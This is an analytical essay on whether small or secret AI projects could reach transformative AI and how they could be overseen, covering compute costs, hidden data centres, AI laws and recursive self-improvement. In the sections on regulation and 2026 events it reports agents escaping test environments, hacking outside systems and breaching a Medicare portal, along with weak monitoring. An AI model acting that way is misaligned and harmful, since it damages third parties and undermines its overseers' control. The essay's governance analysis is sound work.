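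The price of a training run also excludes the cost of data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues, mainly from experience, that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Byrnes agrees, and notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on material from human experts. A reader of his summer post guessed that these companies have in effect employed around 100,000 people with roughly a graduate student's skills to give feedback for training. A company with 50 employees could buy such data too, but its staff count would then be a poor measure of how many people had helped to build its model.

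A small team could save some money by starting from a model another developer had released for download. Kaplan's figures suggest that later training can add a lot to a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scored 149 on a general index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicts text noticeably better than either but scored only 137. Careful reinforcement learning therefore raised o3's score more than better text prediction raised GPT-4.5's. The team would still have to pay for its own reinforcement learning, and it couldn't download the large companies' best models.

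### Do efficiency gains help small teams?

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so the $210 million run should become cheaper. Estimates of the pace vary widely. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that both figures are misleading. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That estimate excludes the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and the best settings for training it.

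MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at a slightly different question, which is how quickly it becomes cheaper to match something that another model can already do. Its overall estimate for the next year is a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. If each rate held for two years, the run would cost:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Cost after two years |
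|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithm only | 1.3 times | $124 million |
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | $26 million |
| Amodei | 4 times | $13 million |
| MIRI, matching an existing ability | 20 times | $0.5 million |

Even in the most optimistic row, a small team reaches only the abilities that the leaders had two years earlier. The leaders will have advanced since then, because they benefit from most of the same improvements. If those older abilities were enough to transform the world, the large companies would probably have started doing so already. Public efficiency gains can therefore let a small team match the leaders' earlier abilities for less money, but to build transformative AI first, the team needs an improvement that its rivals don't have.

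There are real examples of following cheaply. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released nanochat, a program that trains a small language model for $73. The model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests one way to account for the 600-fold drop over seven years:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

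By this rough breakdown, data made the largest single contribution. Karpathy could use educational text that other people had carefully selected.

Efficiency gains may also favour teams that already have a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. They tested important innovations from that period in small models, and these explained less than a factor of ten. Other innovations in the literature explained less than another factor of ten. Together they explained less than a factor of 100, which left most of the improvement unexplained.

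Some innovations help more as models grow. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains from algorithmic progress to these. The most important example is the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. As an illustration, Byrnes supposes that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A forecaster who compared the two years would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if the algorithm had stayed the same and only the compute had increased. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such cases as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

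A small team that hopes to use current methods with less compute would therefore get less out of the best innovations than a large company would. The team might not even recognise them, because an idea that saves 90% of the compute in an enormous model may look unremarkable in a small one.

Byrnes nevertheless finds some encouragement for his view. Greenblatt expects a new method to need a long series of improvements before it becomes efficient, and language models are the usual example. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a couple of big ideas produced most of the efficiency gains in language models, and the many small ones added little. Byrnes thinks a brain-like method would also get close to its best efficiency soon after its discovery. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that one case is weak evidence. The case also supports only half of his argument, because although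 it suggests that few ideas are necessary, those ideas mainly helped people with a great deal of compute.

### Few people, many chips

Some investors are already backing small teams at neolabs, which are recent, heavily funded AI start-ups that put long-term research before products. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code. If the total includes Safe Superintelligence's $8 billion and the $2 billion raised by Thinking Machines Lab, the other 27 have an average of about $480 million each. That would pay for two runs of 10^26 FLOP and leave very little for experiments.

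Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, has $8 billion, which would pay for 38 such runs and comes to roughly $160 million per employee. Nvidia provided $5 billion of it, and Globes expects Nvidia to get that money back when Safe Superintelligence buys its processors. The company's computing budget is therefore much closer to a large company's than to Byrnes's ten H100s.

Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, has explained the bet in interviews, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research is becoming more important again. He also thinks a basic problem with current models is that they are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations.

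In August 2026 Safe Superintelligence seemed about to show some results. Gavin Baker, one of its investors, said it planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, said he had access to what would be the most important new model of the year, but didn't say who had made it. Globes reported speculation that Safe Superintelligence had built a model that keeps learning as it reads, whereas an ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed after training. This would be a significant advance, and continual learning is one of the abilities Byrnes expects from brain-like AI. But the company doesn't appear to have released a model since, and the rumours aren't evidence that it has a working model of this kind.

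Other neolabs have more modest aims. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells a service called Tinker that lets researchers adapt existing models. The company might do very well without trying to build transformative AI.

### What small teams do well

Small teams have a better record at starting new lines of research than at finishing them. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They measured how far each work disrupted its field by looking at what later authors cited:

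disruption = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later works that cite the new work but none of its sources, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the sources. If 60 later papers cite only the new one, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its sources, the score is 0.4. A high score means the new work has largely replaced what came before it. Wu and colleagues found that small teams tended to score higher, while large teams more often developed existing ideas.

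Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and trained their larger translation model on eight chips in three and a half days. The discovery therefore took fairly little compute. Turning it into GPT-4 took thousands of times as many chips and a much larger team. A team that made a similar discovery today could perhaps keep it secret for a while, but on current evidence it would still need a lot of compute to get the full benefit.

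Wu and colleagues' result describes an average, and most small teams never disrupt anything. It also comes from a time when more work required more people. AI agents have changed this in programming and mathematics. Alpöge needed about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Cisco plans to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years. The person leading the project has four weeks to show that it can work.

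He also has unlimited tokens, which matters because agents replace employees with compute. They reduce a small team's need for staff but increase its need for chips. Large companies can also use agents, and on a greater scale. Infobae reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once when it measured how well it supervised them. If each could do the work of one good researcher, together they would finish Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in about nine hours. They clearly can't do that yet. But if agents become good enough to give a team of ten the research capacity of a large laboratory, the companies that make them will have had the same agents earlier, and many more of them.

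## Could a secret project be overseen?

Outsiders can usually tell that a large AI project exists, because it needs buildings, electricity and chips in quantities that are very hard to hide. They have much more trouble finding out what it has built, and the laws of late 2026 make developers reveal only part of it. A project that needed very little computing could hide its existence as well as its results, and most of these laws wouldn't apply to it even if somebody found it.

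### Three kinds of secrecy

Safe Superintelligence keeps its work secret, but newspapers have reported its funding and approximate staff size. Its employees know what it is doing, and its investors presumably know something about it. Nvidia, which supplies its chips, can estimate how much computing power it has. But investors mainly want to know whether a model will make money, and none of these parties is responsible for telling the public whether it is dangerous.

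A large company can sell one model while its staff use a better one. Outsiders can test its products and know where many of its data centres are, but they can't test the internal model. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI Futures Project guesses that a leading company typically announces a new AI ability three to nine months after first having it. It expects companies to restrict information more tightly between groups of staff, so that only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff know what the latest systems can do. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know. Google's secret work on a censored search engine for China and on analysing military drone footage became public in 2018 after employees objected, but a future project might have far fewer employees to object.

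A state can also classify its work, so that anyone who talks about it risks prison. A few legislators and inspectors may have clearance, but independent researchers don't. The US government approved a secret $9 billion package to get AI chips for intelligence agencies such as the NSA and CIA, according to the OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026). The public now knows about the spending but can't tell from it what the agencies will do with the chips.

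### Power, cooling and chips

A project's visibility depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well different methods would find hidden data centres of four sizes, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The last column below assumes a chip speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier estimate of training costs.

| Chips | Power | What an outsider might see | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run |
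|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | An industrial site with its own large power supply | 1 month |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 10 months |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 8 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

Cooling equipment reveals the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or very large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

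A team that wanted to train a leading general model would therefore have to use a site that satellites can probably find, wait for years, or spread the work over many small sites. A science-only system could be much easier to hide. AlphaProof's main training took at most about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in under six months. The site for a secret theorem prover might resemble a supermarket, making it hard for a government to identify.

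Electricity use is a limited clue to where data centres are. They draw nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes them from most offices and shops, but not from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which also run around the clock. There are somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites would raise at most about 66 false alarms among those above 10 MW, which inspectors could visit, but as many as 1,500 among those above 0.1 MW. A state could also avoid using the grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate enough power for a very large data centre.

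Sales records account for more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them, but has located only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave a rough upper limit of about a million chips for the largest hidden cluster. That limit is still ten times the largest cluster size in the table.

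Chips also go missing in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) recounts that American authorities have hidden location trackers in some server shipments, but a tracker shows only where a chip went, not what its owner is training.

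A determined state could also conceal the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a very large data centre on the seabed might escape detection completely once it was running. Satellites would be more likely to spot the cable-laying ships and fabrication yards during construction. The biggest obstacle is maintenance. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repairs, so an old mine would be a much more convenient site.

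### How likely is a hidden project to be noticed?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the Skunkworks scenario, now leads the AI Futures Project, whose *Plan A* describes an agreement in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

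A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate, which assumes that China started hiding chips a year before the agreement and that both sides did their jobs well. It gives an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The US would become suspicious much more easily, but a president may not want to break a treaty over a suspicion. The AI Futures team disagreed among themselves about these figures and remain very uncertain.

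The percentages make the hidden project sound smaller than it would be. The world would have far more chips by then, so the middle estimate, before allowing for detection, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Working together, these could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about two days. *Plan A* is reassuring mainly if a project needs a large share of the world's computing to get ahead. If a certain amount is enough to build a dangerous system, whatever the world total, a country could hide that amount within 1% of the world's computing, and the amount needed will shrink as algorithms improve.

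*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors could also check building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Spies, interviews and whistleblowers could help too, and governments could use them almost immediately. But nobody has yet built most of the system that an international agreement would need. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special monitoring hardware.

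### The Manhattan Project

The project to build the first atomic bombs was kept secret even from people who should have overseen it. Between 1942 and 1945 the United States spent about $2 billion on it and employed around 125,000 people at the peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Harry Truman, who ran a Senate committee on waste in war spending, agreed not to investigate the project's plants and learned the full details only after he became president in April 1945. The public learned of the project that August, when the US bombed Hiroshima.

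The Soviet Union knew much earlier, although American counterintelligence worked hard to prevent it. One agent spent more than two years as a hotel clerk, and others posed as painters, exterminators and gamblers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Several Soviet agents and sympathisers still got past them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the bomb's design and confessed only in 1950.

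Secrecy can itself reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If a group of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing today, their rivals would probably notice too.

So a very large project stayed secret for about three years from the public and from most of the politicians who might have questioned it, while its main rival was reading its plans. Wartime censorship and the absence of satellites helped. A modern equivalent couldn't hide its size, though the government could still keep quiet about what it was computing. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national American project could collect about 27 million H100-equivalents. At 1.3 kW each, they would draw 35 GW, or nearly 9 GW if newer chips needed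 only a quarter of the power.

Theft would also be worse this time. The Soviets had the bomb's design in 1945 but took until 1949 to make the fissile material and test a copy. A trained model is a file, so a thief with enough chips could run it at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state hacking organisations with more than 1,000 staff that could recruit insiders and tamper with hardware while attacking the network. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, warns that a national project would be difficult to secure.

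### Which rules apply?

Most AI laws apply only when a model crosses some line, such as a quantity of training compute, a breadth of ability, or release to the public. Each line leaves out some of the projects discussed here:

| Law | Narrow science model | Low-compute project | Model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | In dispute |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
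| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

The EU's rules for advanced models apply to "general-purpose" ones, which can do many tasks competently. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

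A weather model fails the EU AI Act's test of generality however much compute it uses. Hubinger's STEM AI might pass if it could read papers and answer questions across many sciences. But the Act also exempts models used solely for scientific research, which could help a company avoid its rules by keeping a STEM AI in-house. It exempts national security entirely, so a state programme could ignore it.

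The exemption now in dispute covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the exemption means the law doesn't cover this testing. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

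The Commission could reasonably reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent attacking a real company's computers is arguably being tested in those conditions. But the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials rather than accidents, so a court may have to decide. The Commission could also point out that developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 line, which can happen well before release.

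California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a broad, adaptable model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and send summaries of any catastrophic risks from internal use of their models to the state's emergency office. This improves on laws that take effect only at release, but the public doesn't see the summaries. The revenue test also leaves a gap. Safe Superintelligence is well funded but has no product to sell, so it would escape the duties for large developers even if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

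New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The act will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

The project that Steven Byrnes expects would fall below all of these thresholds. Ten H100s running for two weeks would do about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's lowest threshold and a 20,000th of California's. Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international agreements. The strictest would start monitoring at 16 H100s or 10^22 FLOP, which is still more than Byrnes's project would use.

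### What outsiders learned in 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The company could evidently detect a serious problem and withstand the disruption of stopping. But outsiders have largely had to rely on its own account of what happened, and a company that quietly continued might never have given one.

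At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before each increase in capability. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This would be a poor measure for the systems discussed here, because a model of fluids doesn't predict text at all, and a brain-like AI might be extremely capable before it was good at predicting text. Even among language models, perplexity can miss large differences in ability, as it does with GPT-4o and o3.

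Australia's experience was worse. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's reporting rule might not have helped, because it focuses on incidents that involve death, injury or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, and because a report would have gone to California rather than to the Australian government.

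METR had more inside access. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training of the models. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

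METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for outside review, since a reader of the published report would have been too optimistic. It is also slightly worrying, because Anthropic had agreed to the review, and a company with more to hide presumably wouldn't agree to one.

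The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so even their own staff may struggle to tell whether the oversight works.

### The case for a closed project

Publishing can give dangerous knowledge to people who will use it badly. Five days after Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. The report didn't contain enough to copy the whole project, but it hinted at which approaches would work. Soviet engineers used it as a textbook and a checklist of problems to solve, according to *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*. If someone found Byrnes's cheap learning method, posting it online would be much more drastic, because he thinks tens of thousands of groups could then train a superintelligence.

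Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI have long taken this danger seriously. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because its results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Yudkowsky lists the ability to keep research secret among the things a responsible project would need. If such a project's methods leaked, a rival could copy them and skip the safety work, and the project would lose the time it needed to do that work itself.

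Secrecy could also prevent a race from starting. A company that announces a breakthrough tells its competitors that the breakthrough is possible and gives their investors a reason to fund efforts to replicate it. If the company says nothing, it might be able to use a six-month lead for testing. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it feasible, and potentially desirable, for a company to keep very rapid AI progress secret, even without the government's help.

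This argument holds only if the project is both secret and well run, and Yudkowsky's list also includes trustworthy leadership, strong security and a commitment to the common good. A lead improves safety only if the project that holds it slows down. The Manhattan Project also suggests that the rival most likely to race is the one most likely to discover the project. MIRI now puts much more effort into an international agreement to halt everyone's development of superintelligence. A secret project would be the main threat to that agreement.

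### The case against

Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, though not their customers' conversations. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argues that this would improve safety research and let outsiders see when a company was taking unsafe shortcuts. A closed project has fewer critics, and they work for the people they are criticising. If they all share a mistaken assumption about how the system works, nobody else can notice it.

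He is just as concerned about power. A company that controlled an enormous workforce of AIs could choose their loyalties, and he thinks people deserve to know what values it has chosen. He notes that a superintelligence would be far more useful than a nuclear arsenal for winning an election at home. A secret STEM AI would perhaps be less useful in politics, but its owners could still keep a new weapon to themselves.

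Openness would also let other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo sees this as an advantage because it would prevent a monopoly, but his plan combines it with an agreement that stops everyone from rushing ahead. Without that agreement, full publication could speed up the race that defenders of secrecy fear.

Separating methods from results narrows the disagreement between the two sides. A developer can tell a regulator, without explaining how to train such a model, that its new model can break into hospital networks. The disclosure still reveals that such a model is possible, as the Smyth Report did for the atomic bomb, but far fewer people need to hear it. Lockheed's Skunk Works operated on roughly these terms with the Air Force.

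### Letting somebody in

Whistleblowers are the easiest way to find out what a closed project is doing. Suppose each employee who sees a serious danger has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 such employees a report is almost certain, but with ten the chance is only 40%. Automated research and sealed teams make oversight harder because fewer employees see the danger, even if every remaining employee is honest.

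California's law protects staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job involves managing such risks. An engineer who happened to notice something would have to rely more on general employment law. Whistleblowers also have to be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes its author as somewhat more optimistic than before that they would be, and advises potential whistleblowers to decide in advance what they would need to see, whom they would tell and what evidence would convince that person.

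In a state programme, warnings have to go through secret channels. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends reports at regular intervals, and also whenever the project passes a compute threshold or finds a worrying ability. It also recommends giving staff formal ways to dissent and an emergency route to senior officials. These measures don't involve telling the public how the system works, but they depend on senior officials wanting to hear bad news.

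Outside evaluators can check what employees and managers report if they can see the internal model and the examples a company would rather leave out. Bengio and colleagues list secure access for independent third parties among their research priorities. The developer usually decides how much access to give. A law could give evaluators a right to access, and could cover models from the day staff start using them.

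Kokotajlo also suggests limiting how much computing a company may use in-house, for example by requiring it to use 80% to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Inspectors might find this easier to check than a model's abilities. But the rule would effectively ban Safe Superintelligence, which has no customers, and it would do nothing about a narrow system that needed only a small share of a large company's chips. For a system like that, a better trigger for oversight would be what it can do, such as designing toxic molecules.

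A low-compute project would leave regulators with very little to inspect. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that it is probably better for governments to know about all the giant data centres, but only marginally. He also thinks that the people most likely to find the new method are currently experimenting with toy models and publishing their results. The work is therefore public while it looks harmless, and the researchers would have a reason to hide it only once it began to succeed.

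## How would each route change the speed of takeoff?

Training an AI only on science would probably slow takeoff, unless its developers let it work on AI research. Secrecy might not change the speed much, but it would give everyone else far less warning. Both conclusions depend on how much AI can contribute to its own development. By late 2026, AI's help seemed to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, though the evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind was much weaker.

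### When AI research speeds itself up

If a model does a large share of a company's coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round also leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

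AI research is a technical field, so it falls within the sandbox that Hubinger proposed for a STEM AI. A STEM AI might be worse at AI research than a general model, because a lot of the work involves people, such as learning whether users find a chatbot's answers useful. But it could improve a theorem prover, possibly its own successor, without knowing anything about people.

Letting a STEM AI do AI research would bring back one of Hubinger's main worries, that a system that considers only technical problems might build one that considers other things. A cautious developer would therefore confine it to a field like biology or materials. It could then speed up AI only indirectly, for example by designing a better chip, which somebody would have to manufacture before anyone could train a model on it.

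Investors may prefer the less cautious order, in which AI automates machine learning research before other sciences. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three former colleagues in August 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up has 43 employees and $1.2 billion. Its agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to plan more. The company will start with machine learning and move on to medicine, materials and energy later. Dean reports that the agents have already completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of improving models and infrastructure, but there is no evidence yet that they can develop a more powerful AI by themselves.

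Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so later improvements take more work. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Then

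time for the next doubling of effort = 2^(1 − *r*) × time for the last one

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer.

For example, suppose the first doubling of effort takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.5, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The next doubling needs twice as much effort, but research is now 2.8 times as fast, so it takes 8.5 months. If *r* is 0.7, efficiency rises by a factor of 1.6, and the next doubling takes almost 15 months.

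| Doubling of total effort | Time if *r* = 0.7 | Time if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 18.2 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 22.4 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 27.6 months | 3 months |
| Total gain in efficiency | 11 times in 7.9 years | 181 times in 2.8 years |

Taken literally, the formula with *r* = 1.5 implies infinitely many doublings within about three and a half years. Real software must have some maximum efficiency, so the acceleration would stop at some point, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

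The example also assumes that research needs only thinking. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and even a million agents can't do much if they are all waiting for the same chips. Suppose that doubling the amount of thinking, with the same chips for experiments, multiplies research output by only 2^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Progress then accelerates only if *a* × *r* is above 1. If *a* is 0.5, even the favourable value of *r* = 1.5 makes *a* × *r* only 0.75, so progress does not accelerate.

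Nobody has a reliable value for *a* either. More efficient software would help by letting many experiments run on less compute. But some ideas work only in large models, so developers can't always test them with little compute. The agents also use compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. In September, OpenAI had suggested that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

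### How good is AI at AI research?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons on a set of mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

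The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the doubling time could also be off if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks.

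Models do worse when a task needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work inside AI companies is also harder for models than the benchmark suggests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that models can complete tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on the benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while someone who knows the particular field or code may be up to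 ten times faster.

Agents still complete some tasks longer than these horizons. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that their horizon at least doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have grown almost fourfold. OpenAI warns that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

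According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), some OpenAI researchers complain that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing. They also complain that agents produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. Another researcher has no confidence that people will keep their advantage in ideas for long. Better taste could speed up research considerably. If experiments are the bottleneck, an AI that chose them twice as efficiently would be a bit like doubling the chips available to run them.

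OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, as Infobae also reported. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on the initial training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another had the main idea himself but couldn't get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.

Models can therefore already speed up research once someone has set its direction. They may soon do more to set the direction too, but on this evidence people still supply most of the new ideas. The feedback loop could already be quite strong if AI research depends mainly on thousands of well-chosen small improvements. If progress depends mainly on rare ideas, the loop will remain weak until models supply more of them.

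### Have the companies actually sped up?

The strongest evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. The company's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

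In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a much larger speedup, with the latest internal model letting them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate for the whole company. If 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the company would be about twice as fast.

AI's true effect may well be smaller. The index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to spending and other inputs. But METR's findings were stronger than some well-informed people had expected. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only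 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

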